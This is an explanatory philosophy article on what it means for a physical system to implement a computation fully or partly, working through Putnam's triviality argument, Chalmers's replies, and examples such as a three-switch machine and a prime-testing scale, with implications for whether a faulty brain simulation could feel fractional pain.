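# Partial implementation of computations and fractional experience

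## What it means for a physical system to run a computation, fully or partly

A physical system implements a computation only partly when it makes errors, leaves pieces out, loses detail, or matches the computation only under an odd interpretation of its states. These cases matter to the philosophy of mind because of computationalism, the view that running a suitable computation is enough for having a mind or an experience. A computer might, for example, simulate a human brain, neuron by neuron, in the state that goes with severe pain. If computationalism is true and the computer runs the simulation properly, there is a pain. If the hardware gets some of the steps wrong, there might still be a pain, or no pain, or part of one, and it is not obvious what part of a pain would be.

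Real computers sometimes get steps wrong. Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, reported that some processors at Google made occasional errors that manufacturing tests had missed. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that the number of faulty chips that pass testing and reach data centres is at least ten times the published industry targets. Some of these faults crash the program. Others let it finish normally with a wrong answer, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Meta, Google and Alibaba still see it in production despite extensive checks. The consequence of a wrong step is much harder to describe in a simulated brain than in a payroll program, where someone gets the wrong pay. The philosopher Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of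 experience*, imagined a mind-program running on logic gates that follow their rule 95% of the time, and argued that such a machine can produce a fractional number of minds.

The puzzle takes this form only for someone who grants computationalism, at least for the sake of argument. Bostrom explicitly grants a weak version, on which a powerful enough digital computer running a suitable program would in fact have experiences. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, defends a similar thesis and calls it "quite controversial". Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, list three claims behind computationalism that a critic can deny separately: that the brain's relevant dynamics are computable in principle, that hardware which could physically exist could carry out the simulation, and that the simulation would preserve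 whatever functional organisation mental states depend on. A critic might hold, for instance, that the function of pain includes its effects on hormones and bodily regulation, and that these are more than data processing, in which case even a flawless simulation may lack pain. For a computationalist, the difficulty starts with the third claim, because a faulty simulation preserves only some of the functional organisation.

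### States, tables and mappings

A computation is an abstract pattern consisting of a set of states and, for each state, a rule that fixes the next one. The transition table lists every state with its successor. Many computations also take inputs, and their tables need a row for every pairing of a state with an input. A run is the one sequence of states that a system actually goes through.

A computer or a brain, by contrast, is a physical object whose states are voltages, temperatures and chemical concentrations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the name "the problem of computational implementation" to the question of how such an object can perform an abstractly defined computation. Every answer relevant here uses a mapping, a rule that assigns states of the physical system to states of the computation. For example, an engineer might count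 any voltage above some level on a wire as a 1 and anything below it as a 0.

Physical states are easy to map onto computational states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun through the temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, just like a device that flips its output at every step. If matching the sequence were enough, the rock would implement that device. The philosopher Hilary Putnam developed this kind of argument into a theorem about every ordinary physical object. The result is awkward for computationalists because, as *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) points out, a free choice of mapping lets anyone match any physical system to any computation, and whether a thing is conscious would then depend on the observer.

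Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, therefore requires more than a matching sequence. On this account, a system implements a computation if there is a mapping under which, for every row of the transition table, being in any physical state that maps to the row's first entry causes the system to go into a physical state that maps to the second. The causation must be lawful, so a coincidence does not count. The rock fails because the sun warms it; being at temperature T does not cause it to reach T+1. The condition also covers rows that a particular run never reaches, so it concerns the system's counterfactual behaviour, meaning what the system would have done in states or with inputs that did not occur. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, include the same requirement in their definition, which says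 that the match must hold across the whole range of inputs and disturbances for which the computation is defined.

The word "simulation" can mislead here. As Kanai and Ma use the term, a climate model simulates a storm because people interpret its variables as pressure, temperature and wind, so whether it counts as a simulation depends partly on those people. A computationalist who expects pain in a brain simulation has to make the stronger claim that the computer implements the computation on which the pain depends, however anyone interprets its numbers.

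A physical system also doesn't perform just one computation. Chalmers accepts that every physical system implements a trivial computation with one state, that most implement a two-state cycle, and that a desktop machine implements a text editor, a clock and many sub-computations at once. The notion of implementation still isn't empty, because very few systems implement any given complex computation. The useful question is therefore always whether a system implements a particular computation, and how well.

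### A machine with three switches

A small example makes it possible to write a whole transition table down. Three switches, A, B and C, are each either on (1) or off (0), and all three update at the same moment. With a dash for the next value, the rules are:

- A' = B and C
- B' = A or C
- C' = not A

At the next step, A will be on if B and C are both on now, B will be on if A or C (or both) is on now, and C will be on if A is off now. The system has eight states, each written as three digits in the order ABC, and eight transitions.

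| State now | State next | Part of the cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 001 | no |
| 001 | 011 | yes |
| 010 | 001 | yes |
| 011 | 111 | yes |
| 100 | 010 | no |
| 101 | 010 | no |
| 110 | 010 | yes |
| 111 | 110 | yes |

From 001 the machine goes to 011, 111, 110, 010 and back to 001, and it repeats this cycle forever. It has to end up in a loop because it has no inputs, finitely many states and only one successor for each state. The states 000, 100 and 101 lie outside the cycle. Each leads into it in one step, but no state leads to any of them, so the machine can be in 101 only if someone starts it there or a disturbance puts it there. Someone watching an undisturbed run from 001 will only ever see five of the eight rows used.

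A run of any larger computation leaves a far greater share of the table unvisited. Chalmers considers a computation with 1,000 parts, each of which can take ten values. Its table has at least 10^1000 rows, and no practical run could visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

The table can be read as eight bare labels, each followed by another label. It then describes a finite-state automaton, a computation whose states have no inner structure. It can also be read as listing the values of three separate parts, in which case it describes what Chalmers calls a combinatorial-state automaton. Any physical object with enough distinguishable conditions has candidates for the eight labels, but a system that implements the three-part version must have three distinct parts, each of which responds to the others in the right way.

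### Five ways of falling short

Suppose first that the steps are unreliable. Each switch obeys its rule 95% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, independently of its neighbours. One trip round the cycle takes fifteen switch updates, so the chance that the machine goes through the same states as a perfect one is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46%. Chalmers leaves it a little open how reliable a system must be to implement a computation. He writes that the right transition must follow in "all (or perhaps most)" situations.

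A machine can also make no errors on its actual run and still lack the right counterfactual behaviour. Suppose a rotating drum, like the one in a music box, sets the three switches to 001, 011, 111, 110 and 010 in turn. If someone sets the switches to 101 by hand, the drum moves them to the next setting in its series, whether or not the rules call for it. Kanai and Ma discuss a similar device, a "trace player", which stores one sequence of outputs and displays it. For Chalmers, a system that mirrors only the rows it visits leaves the automaton "not fully implemented". Whether this should make any difference to experience is a separate question. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the difficulty: computation depends on what could have happened, while experience presumably depends only on what does happen.

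An implementation can also lose detail. A device might record how many switches are on but not which ones. This reduces the eight states to four, and the current count alone doesn't determine the next one. If exactly one switch is on, the next count is two if that switch is C, and one if it is A or B. Brain simulations lose detail in a similar way when they round numbers or treat a group of neurons as a single unit. But some loss has to be harmless. Kanai and Ma point out that no two physical systems agree in every microscopic detail, so requiring an exact match would rule out every realistic candidate, including biological ones.

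Missing parts make an implementation partial in a different way. If we remove switch C and have A and B read a permanent 0 in its place, the rule for A always gives 0 and B copies A's previous value, so within two steps both switches are off for good. A and B still follow their own rules perfectly, but the system is incomplete. A brain simulation without a cerebellum would be incomplete in the same sense, however accurately it simulated the rest.

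The last kind of imperfection is a contrived mapping. Suppose the rock warms through five successive temperatures, which we label 001, 011, 111, 110 and 010. Every state appears in the right order, but only because whoever wrote the labels worked out the order beforehand. A false implementation like this satisfies a definition of implementation (a very lax one, in the rock's case), but the mapping does the computing rather than the system. Calling the rock a poor implementation of the three-switch machine, as if it were a noisy copy, seems to overstate what the rock does.

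All five are shortfalls from a particular target computation, and can disappear if the target changes. Chalmers notes that simple changes extend the definition of implementation to probabilistic automata, whose tables give probabilities for the next state instead of fixing it. The machine with 95% switches perfectly implements a probabilistic three-switch machine, but imperfectly implements the machine in the table. Brains are noisy and partly random, so anyone who wants to call a brain simulation unreliable first has to decide how much of that noise is part of the computation that matters.

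### How good, how much, how bad

How well a computer implements the pain computation, how much pain there is, and how bad that pain is are separate questions that are easy to conflate. Going from "the computer implements 85% of the pain computation" to "there is 85% of a pain" needs an argument, and going from there to "it is 85% as bad" needs another.

To get from implementation to experience, Kanai and Ma explicitly assume, but do not prove, that a small difference in the relevant organisation makes at most a proportionally small difference to consciousness. Their result about approximate copies depends on this stability assumption, which they make for the systems the result covers. Someone who thinks that experience switches on at a threshold will reject the assumption, at least near the threshold, and hold that a pain can be wholly present at 85% and wholly absent at 84%.

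"Part of a pain" can also mean several different things. Fractional experience is a non-whole quantity of an experience, with no change in how it feels. In Bostrom's example, the quantity of a certain pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3 units, but the pain feels just the same. There is less of it in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a given pain than when two people do. A mild toothache, by contrast, is a whole experience of a mild pain. With a 30% chance of a pain, there may be no pain at all. A partial experience lacks some of the content of the full one. For example, it might include the ache but not the sound of the dentist's drill.

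An experience is indeterminate if there is no fact about whether it occurs. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, compares such cases to a man just short of baldness, or to a turquoise that is neither clearly blue nor clearly green. He distinguishes them from definite experiences with vague contents, such as picturing a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles. When we count minds, a fractional case has a number below one, whereas an indeterminate case has no fact about the number. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *Counting Subjects*, allow for both, writing of cases "indeterminate or intermediate between zero subjects and one".

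Moral importance is still unsettled. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* raises the question of whether pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness. This is part of a wider uncertainty about how the quantities of an experience affect its value, including whether its duration should be measured in clock time or as the subject feels it. If quantities of pain add up, 0.3 units of a pain are 0.3 times as bad as one unit. Another approach is to multiply the moral value of an experience by an implementation weight, a number that reflects how well the system implements the computation behind it. Anyone who both reduces the quantity and applies the weight needs to explain why this does not count the same defect twice.

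This suggests an order for judging the simulated brain on bad hardware. First, we need conditions for implementing a computation that exclude the warming rock, and we need to decide whether those conditions should cover behaviour that nothing ever triggers. If the computer meets them, we need to measure how closely its states and transitions match those of the target computation. Next, we can ask how any mismatch affects the pain. The moral weight comes last, because until then it is unclear what pain, if any, we are assessing.

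## Why matching one run is not enough: Putnam's theorem and Chalmers's reply

The warming rock matched a device that only flips between 0 and 1, but Putnam's conclusion was much broader. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that every ordinary open system (any object that its surroundings can affect) implements every finite-state automaton. If running some automaton is enough for a mind, a computationalist has to grant that a rock has one too. Putnam preferred to give up the computational theory. Chalmers developed his own definition of implementation in 1996 in reply to the proof. He also found ways to repair most of the proof against his own objections, and the repaired versions show how closely a system can match a computation without seeming to run it.

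### How a rock passes through ABABABA

Putnam needs to assume that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. He argues that electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from natural clocks reaches every ordinary object and keeps changing it slightly. Chalmers suspects there are exceptions, since signals from several sources might cancel out, but he accepts the assumption. A proof that covered only objects that never repeat a state would still be a strong result.

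A rock's phase space is an abstract space with one point for each total state the rock could be in. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock traces a path through this space. Putnam cuts the path into seven regions, one for each minute, and labels them s1 to s7. The regions don't overlap, because the rock never returns to an earlier state, so at each moment it is in exactly one of them.

Next we choose an automaton. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other, so over seven steps it must go through ABABABA. He defines physical state a as the disjunction "in s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and physical state b as the disjunction "in s2 or s4 or s6". If a maps to A and b maps to B, the rock goes through ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:07.

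The same recipe works for any other automaton without inputs. Started at 001, the three-switch machine goes through 001, 011, 111, 110, 010, 001 and 011 in seven steps. If we map "s1 or s6" to 001, "s2 or s7" to 011, s3 to 111, s4 to 110 and s5 to 010, the rock matches this machine. A forum post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, points out that a list of consecutive integers would work as well as the rock, with the number N standing for the Nth step.

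Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar conclusion. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including whatever program the brain runs. Searle gave no proof, but Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes one that Copeland later supplied, which works if the program's storage slots may sit in different parts of the wall at different times. Shagrir also notes that the result would be odd for computer science, because people work hard to find faster algorithms, yet a rock would already be running the slow and the fast algorithm for the same problem simultaneously.

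Searle thought a tighter definition of computation could probably block the result. His deeper complaint was that 0s and 1s are labels that observers assign, unlike mass or gravity, and that no tightening would change this. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that implementation need not be trivial even if everything computes everything. Once the context fixes one way of regarding a system computationally, the claim that the system implements a particular computation is substantial. That seems right for engineers, who settle which voltages count as 1 before they test a chip. The argument helps a computationalist about pain much less, because whether something is in pain shouldn't depend on which way of regarding it is salient to somebody else.

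### What the rock would have done

Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection to Putnam's proof that "in s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a natural state of a rock. He sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it, and the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. He also rejects the objection that Putnam's states vary with time, because the times only pick out regions of phase space, and those regions stay fixed.

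Chalmers's own objections are about what it takes for "if the system is in a, it goes into b" to be true. On a weak reading, it is true if b followed a every time the rock was in a between 12:00 and 12:07. On the reading he wants, b would follow however the system came to be in a. He calls this a strong conditional, and his definition requires one for every row of the transition table.

The rock isn't reliable enough for that. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock could have left its path through phase space and ended up in a state that the mapping doesn't cover. Putnam tried to show that a causes b by arguing that a mathematically omniscient being who knew the rock's state and its surroundings could work out what came next. But this being would also need to know the conditions around the rock during the following minute, and Chalmers objects that this information is illegitimate.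 The present state is supposed to bring about the next one, but here the next state also depends on the future surroundings.

The states outside the run are a separate problem. Putnam's mapping assigns no physical state to 000, 100 or 101, since the three-switch machine never visits them on this run. We could pick some leftover physical state of the rock and map it to 101. On the weak reading, the row "101 goes to 010" is then true only because the rock is never in the chosen state, so it never fails to make the transition. On the strong reading, the row is true only if the rock would go on to a state that maps to 010 if it were in the chosen state, and the construction gives us no reason to expect that.

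Putnam had anticipated a slightly different objection from counterfactuals. He complained that claims about what would have happened if the system had *not* been in state *a* depend on how similar one possible world is to another, and that this similarity is hopelessly vague. Chalmers replies that his conditionals don't need any such comparison, because they apply whether or not the circumstances resemble the actual ones.

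A good clock avoids the reliability objection but not the one about unvisited states. Suppose a counter advances by one every second, never repeats, and works in any weather. We map 1 to 001, 2 to 011, 3 to 111, 4 to 110, 5 to 010, 6 to 001 again, and so on. The counter lawfully mirrors all five transitions of the cycle, but it gets only five of the table's eight rows right, because no reading corresponds to 000, 100 or 101. The rock gets no row right in the strong sense, yet under Chalmers's definition neither the counter nor the rock implements the computation.

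In *Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes*, Schweizer (2012) argues against looking for a sharp line. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has unlimited storage, so no physical device can do everything its rules call for. Schweizer calls a pocket calculator that accepts only six digits an approximate implementation of addition, since it can't add a million to a million. In his view, how many counterfactuals a device supports is always a matter of degree, with a single run on a single input as the limiting case, and where we draw the line above that depends on our purposes.

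This is most convincing for machines with infinitely many possible inputs. The three-switch machine has only eight rows, so requiring all eight to be right is hardly arbitrary. The calculator may also completely implement a more limited automaton that adds numbers of up to six digits and shows an error for anything longer. But if a finite table has 10^1000 rows, probably no real device gets every row right, and something like Schweizer's scale is then hard to avoid.

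Schweizer also rejects the demand for reliability. He imagines Searle carrying out a program by hand, flipping a coin at each step and following the rule only if it lands heads. One trip round the three-switch cycle takes five flips, so Searle would get heads on all of them one time in 32. Schweizer says that Searle would then have implemented the procedure, because the right states occurred in the right order. He distinguishes performing a computation, which is an actual event, from instantiating a complete formalism, which involves counterfactuals and comes in degrees. The distinction is useful even to someone who agrees with Chalmers about the word "implement". It does not settle which of the two an experience would depend on.

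### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows how to get round both of his objections. The object needs a clock, which goes through its states reliably whatever the surroundings, and a dial, which has as many settings as we like and stays where someone puts it. He proves that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. These requirements are easy to meet. Chalmers suggests that patterns of radioactive decay might serve as a clock, and marks on a rock as a dial.

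A dial with four settings is enough for the three-switch machine. Setting 1 is the actual one, and the clock readings under it map to the cycle as before. The cycle leaves out 000, 100 and 101. We map the first clock reading under setting 2 to 000 and the later readings to the states that follow 000 in the table. We use settings 3 and 4 in the same way for 100 and 101.

| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 | Dial at 3 | Dial at 4 |
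|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | 000 | 100 | 101 |
| 2 | 011 | 001 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 111 | 011 | 001 | 001 |
| 4 | 110 | 111 | 011 | 011 |
| 5 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 111 |
| 6 | 001 | 010 | 110 | 110 |
| 7 | 011 | 001 | 010 | 010 |

Each state in the grid has its correct successor directly below it. For example, 001 appears in every column and is always followed by 011. If someone had turned the dial to 4 before the clock started, the system would have begun in 101 and moved to 010, as the transition table requires. The mapping now covers all eight states, and all eight strong conditionals are true.

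The clock must not repeat. If it returned to its first reading after twelve ticks, a system with the dial at 2 would return to 000, which the three-switch machine never re-enters. The clock also must not stop, because its last reading would have no successor. Chalmers therefore assumes an infinite sequence of clock states, which he thinks most continuous physical systems probably contain.

The dial also shows why the number of correct rows is a poor measure of how well a system implements a computation. With one setting the device gets five of the eight rows right, and each further setting adds one. It fails Chalmers's definition with three settings and meets it with four, although the fourth setting makes it no more like three interacting switches. A machine with three real switches and a bad contact that sends it to the wrong state from 101 also gets seven rows right, the same score as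 the device with three settings. Yet most people would call that machine a slightly broken three-switch machine, and would not call the device a three-switch machine at all.

Putnam's theorem therefore survives in a slightly weaker form. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong kind of computation to describe a mind. Such an automaton can only follow unbranching sequences of states that end in cycles. The three-switch machine has one cycle with three short paths leading into it, and it has no other structure if we treat its states as bare labels. A person, however, could have reacted differently if the world had been different. Chalmers notes that a videotape of someone's life might go through the same sequence of states as the person, but it would not be a cognitive system.

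One might object that a blind, deaf and completely paralysed person has a mind but no inputs or outputs. Chalmers answers that we can place the system's boundary further inside the brain. Stimulating the person's visual cortex would still change their internal state in complicated ways, even if nothing ever does stimulate it.

### Adding a button

When a machine takes inputs, each row of its table starts from a state and an input. Suppose the three-switch machine gets a button, which doubles the table to sixteen rows. While the button is up, the old rules hold. While it is down, the rule for C changes from C' = not A to C' = A. From 001, the machine now goes to 011 if the button is up and to 010 if it is down.

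The button doesn't affect the clock and dial. With the dial at 1, they go from the first reading to the second whether the button is up or down, and we can map the second reading to 011 or 010 but not both. The two rules for C always give different values, so the same conflict arises at every state. The device gets the eight button-up rows right and the eight button-down rows wrong, and no other mapping could get more than eight of the sixteen rows right.

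Chalmers then repairs the construction again by replacing the clock with an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a tape that records "up" or "down" at each step. We map the blank tape to 001, and every other tape to the state that the three-switch machine would have reached after those inputs. The tape "up, up" maps to 111, and "down, up" maps to 001. Inputs can take the machine from 001 to any state except 100 and 101, so the dial now needs only three settings, one for these tapes and one for each of the two missing states. Whatever is on the tape, the next input extends it into a tape that maps to the right next state, so all sixteen strong conditionals are true.

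If the automaton also has outputs, the system must produce the right output for every sequence of inputs, which a rock usually won't. Putnam accepted this restriction, noting that people can't map physical inputs and outputs to abstract ones as freely as they map internal states. He claimed only that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements the automaton. His original construction doesn't prove even this weaker claim, because it covers only the inputs that actually occur. Chalmers's version proves it for any system that also has an input memory and a dial.

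The result is still troubling. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero for every number it receives with a machine that tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero regardless. If we attach a dial and an input memory to the simple machine, it implements the prime tester, although nothing in it tests for primes. According to Shagrir, Chalmers responded to a critic in 2012 by requiring the dial and the memory to be causally and counterfactually connected to the outputs. In 1996 he had been wary of such a condition because some machines perform complex calculations but always output zero. The real prime tester is one of them, because its calculation makes no difference to its output either.

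For philosophers of mind, the danger is that functionalism would collapse into behaviourism. Functionalists identify a mental state by its role among inputs, outputs and other internal states. Behaviourists identify it with dispositions to behave, so for them two systems that would behave alike in all circumstances have the same mental states. Putnam argued that functionalism implies behaviourism, because any system with the right behaviour would implement the right automaton. On Chalmers's corrected version, this holds for people who carry a video camera to record their inputs and a dial in their pocket. He doesn't think this qualification helps functionalists much. A giant lookup table, which lists an output for every possible series of inputs, might also qualify. Any real table would eventually run out of entries, but human lives are finite too.

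Chalmers has another argument for the same collapse, which does not require cameras or dials. Any two automata with the same input-output behaviour also implement a common, simpler automaton with that behaviour. Suppose a lamp on the three-switch machine shows whether B is on. The lamp is off in both 100 and 101, and both states lead to the same successors, so nobody watching the lamp could tell them apart. A seven-state machine could therefore replace the eight-state one. If a mind depends only on the simplest automaton that produces the behaviour, then any two systems that behave alike have the same mental life. To avoid this conclusion, a functionalist must either say that structure beyond the simplest automaton also matters or stop using finite-state automata to describe minds.

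Chalmers turns to combinatorial-state automata, which require separate, interacting parts, because a finite-state automaton requires no structure within its states. The tape recorder therefore meets every condition for the three-switch machine with a button. The tape "up, up" corresponds to 111, but no part of it corresponds to switch A being on, and its parts don't act on each other as the switches do.

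## Requiring separate interacting parts, and the false matches that remain

Each state of a combinatorial-state automaton is a list of values, and each place in the list has its own rule for computing its next value from the whole current list and any inputs. The rules for the three switches already have this form. The rule "A' = B and C" is for the first place, and the other two rules are for B and C.

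To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a part for each place in the list, and Chalmers requires each part to occupy its own region of space. The mapping assigns each part's states to the values of its place in the list. Every row of the table again needs a strong conditional. If a rule mentions only some of the parts, the conditional can mention only those parts too. For example, B and C being on must turn A on, whatever state A was in before.

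An automaton like this can be hard to implement even without inputs. This gives Chalmers another way to handle the case of a person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed. The person's neurons would affect one another differently if some of them were in different states, even if nothing from outside ever reaches them.

### Why clocks and dials make bad switches

The clock and dial have only two parts, and neither responds to the other the way switches do. We might try to improve on this by giving each switch its own counter, with all three counters advancing together.

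| Counter reading | A's counter maps to | B's counter maps to | C's counter maps to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The counters go round the cycle correctly while they stay in step, but the parts also have to behave correctly in other combinations. Suppose all three counters read 2, which is state 011, and someone turns B's counter back to 1. The state is now 001, so A should stay off, because its rule requires both B and C to be on. But A's counter still goes to 3, which maps to on, because it doesn't respond to B. Giving each counter a dial would not change that.

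The requirement that parts work in every combination can seem too strict. A brain changes physically as it ages, and it might not work properly if one region went back to how it was fifty years earlier. That would hardly show that the brain hadn't been implementing the right computation. Anyone who relaxes the requirement for this reason has to explain why it shouldn't also be relaxed for the three counters.

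### Why each part needs its own region

Without the rule about regions, the clock and dial would qualify. Using the earlier mapping with four dial settings, we could define "A is on" as any joint reading that maps to a state with a 1 in first place, such as clock reading 3 or 4 with the dial at 1. Defining "B is on" and "C is on" in the same way satisfies all eight rows. Chalmers shows that the same trick works for every combinatorial-state automaton, so the conditions for implementing one would reduce to those for implementing the corresponding finite-state automaton.

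Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, shows that list notation achieves little by itself. We can turn any list of values into a single number by using the values as exponents of successive primes. The state 101 becomes 2 × 5 = 10, and 010 becomes 3, so the row "101 goes to 010" becomes "10 goes to 3". The list adds something only if its places must correspond to independent parts of the physical system. Sprevak thinks Chalmers's reply to Putnam depends mainly on this condition, and that nobody has clearly said what "independent" means.

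Requiring each part to occupy a separate region of space is somewhat too strict. Chalmers himself mentions computers with virtual memory, which move a value to wherever there is free space. For these he suggests a two-stage definition, in which the machine implements a more complex automaton in the ordinary way and that automaton is related to the original one purely mathematically. Sprevak adds that radio signals of different frequencies can carry different values through the same place, as can successive pulses in a mercury delay line, an early form of computer memory. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, objects to using space in the definition at all, because a computer in a quantum superposition would presumably still find prime numbers even if the positions of its parts overlapped in the wavefunction.

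Sprevak also argues that separate regions are not enough. We can divide a rock into adjoining regions, each of which implements any automaton we like by Putnam's argument, and treat whatever happens at their borders as inputs and outputs. He concludes that the whole rock then implements any combinatorial-state automaton. He says that giving these transitions counterfactual force "is not hard", but he doesn't show how, and this seems to be the hardest step. Each region would have to respond correctly to every state its neighbours might have been in. Chalmers argues that a system without the right structure can do this only by growing at an enormous rate.

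### Copying everything everywhere

Chalmers's own counterexample is a system of three parts in which, at each step, every part replaces its contents with a copy of what all three contained. If the parts start with the single digits 0, 1 and 1, the system goes through the following stages.

| Step | Contents of each part | State under the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one digit (0 in A, 1 in B, 1 in C) | 011 |
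| 1 | 011 | 111 |
| 2 | 011011011 | 110 |
| 3 | 27 digits | 010 |

The mapping for part A assigns 011 to on because B and C are both on, while the mapping for part C assigns it to on because A is off. Unlike the three counters, this system passes the test of recombining its parts. If someone replaces the contents of part B with 000 after step 1, B counts as off and the state is 101. At the next step, each part contains 011000011, which maps to 010, as the transition table requires.

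This is still a false implementation. The parts would copy one another in the same way whatever the switches' rules were, and only the mapping contains anything like "B and C". With a different mapping, the same copying would match any other automaton with three two-valued parts.

Chalmers finds the system's size reassuring. The contents of each part triple at every step, so after 100 steps they are 3^100 (about 5 × 10^47) times as long. Growth is faster with more parts, and a system that matched a brain this way would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. Chalmers infers that any physically possible system that implements a complex automaton does so because its parts really interact in the right way. He still thinks the definition needs a further condition to exclude the copying system. One could instead accept that something so vast contains every computation,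 as Borges's Library of Babel contains every book. Whether it would also contain minds depends on how computation and minds are linked. If the link is only a law of nature, it implies nothing about minds in a system that could never exist.

The growth in size doesn't prevent false matches for small computations. One trip round the three-switch cycle takes five steps, after which each part contains 243 digits, and a system that size would be easy to build. The growth may prevent false matches for brains, but the definition is still wrong about what it takes to implement a computation.

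### A scale that finds prime numbers

Mallah describes a false implementation that needs no growth. Suppose a scale has a separate spot for each of eight weights of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 grams. If a weight's presence counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the weights represent a binary number, and the pointer shows its value. With only the 16-gram and 1-gram weights on the scale, the pointer shows 17.

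Suppose we map the pointer positions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and so on to "prime" and all the others to "not prime". The scale then reliably gives the right answer for every number from 0 to 255. Each weight has its own spot, and we can add or remove it independently of the others. The scale therefore counts as testing for primes under Chalmers's conditions, although the computation lasts only one step. Mallah adds that we can choose the meaning of each spot separately. If the absence of the 16-gram and 1-gram weights counts as 1, while the other weights keep their usual meaning, the empty scale "computes" that seventeen is prime.

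We could use the scale just as well to answer any other yes-or-no question about these numbers. There are 2^256 (about 10^77) ways to label 256 pointer positions "yes" or "no", and the scale implements the corresponding computation for each.

An objection in Brown (2012), *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, helps explain what has gone wrong. A combinatorial-state automaton can perform any computation in a single step, because its rules can be any function of the whole list of values. A program for finding primes might divide by 2, then by 3, then by 5, but the automaton's table can simply contain the answers. Brown therefore denies that these automata are a model of computation in the usual sense, since they don't show clearly which algorithm a system follows. Without further restrictions, they can even "compute" functions that no algorithm can compute, for example if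 the list of values is infinitely long and the table contains the answers. Brown also suggests that finite automata of this kind without inputs still have trivial implementations, very similar to those they were meant to avoid. In *Implementation and Indeterminacy* (2004), Brown had already complained that combinatorial-state automata are too loosely related to physical implementations.

Sprevak similarly worries about what the translation into lists leaves out. A Turing machine's head controls the computation, while its tape holds the data. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, the head has to pass over every square in between. In a combinatorial-state automaton, the head and the tape are entries in the same list, and any entry can affect any other immediately. This difference matters to a computationalist who thinks experience depends on how a system reaches its results.

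Perhaps we should allow only simple rules that involve a few parts at a time, but this restriction would have to apply to the mapping as well as to the automaton. Restricting only the automaton would make testing for primes take many steps, but the scale could still implement the simple rules. For example, if weights of 4, 2 and 1 grams stand for switches A, B and C, we can map the pointer positions 3 and 7 to on and all the others to off. The result is on exactly when B and C are both on, as the rule for A requires.

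### Restrictions that might exclude the scale

*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen philosophers who have defended the computational theory of mind against arguments like Putnam's. The scale is a useful test of their proposals because it is small, reliable and easy to build, so nobody can dismiss it as a coincidence or a physical impossibility.

Chalmers tentatively suggests a "uniformity" clause, which would require a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he doesn't work it out in detail. Taken literally, the clause doesn't exclude the scale, because the same spring obeys the same law whatever the weights are. The prime tester is odd because it groups pointer positions 17 and 19 together and keeps 18 apart. A clause against odd groupings would need an objective line between natural and unnatural states, which Chalmers could not find for Putnam's rock.

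According to Shagrir, Scheutz accepts only groupings that come from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory. No theory of springs puts the prime-numbered positions in a group of their own, so the scale fails this test. Once we have fixed the theory, the test gives a yes-or-no answer. Shagrir objects that engineers can choose a theory to suit their purposes, but a computationalist can't. If we chose the theory on which brains compute and rocks don't because we already believed that brains have minds and rocks lack them, our reasoning would be circular.

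Mallah instead restricts what a part's physical state can reveal. A pointer at 17 reveals exactly which weights are on the scale, whereas the answer "prime" does not, and the mapping uses this extra information to do the computing. Mallah therefore proposes that a part's physical state, combined with the system's dynamics, should not reveal the earlier values that determined the part's current value, unless the current value alone reveals them. He also requires that the physical state of one part not reveal the values of the others at the same moment. This second requirement replaces Chalmers's rule about regions.

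These rules exclude the scale, the copying system and the clock and dial. An ideal three-switch machine passes. If switch A is on, we can infer that B and C were both on a moment ago, but we could infer that from the value 1 alone. If A is off, we can't infer from its physical state which of them was off.

A real switch might carry slight traces of its earlier inputs, for example in its exact voltage. Mallah suggests a variant that treats each unbroken range of physical values that maps to the same computational value as a single state. This makes small differences in voltage irrelevant but still excludes the prime-testing scale, because 17 lies between 16 and 18, neither of which is prime. The variant would allow a scale with two equal weights and a contact that closes only when both are present. You can't tell from an open contact which weight is missing, so the device is a proper "and"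 gate. Allowing it seems right, because neurons also add up their inputs, and adding isn't what disqualifies the prime tester.

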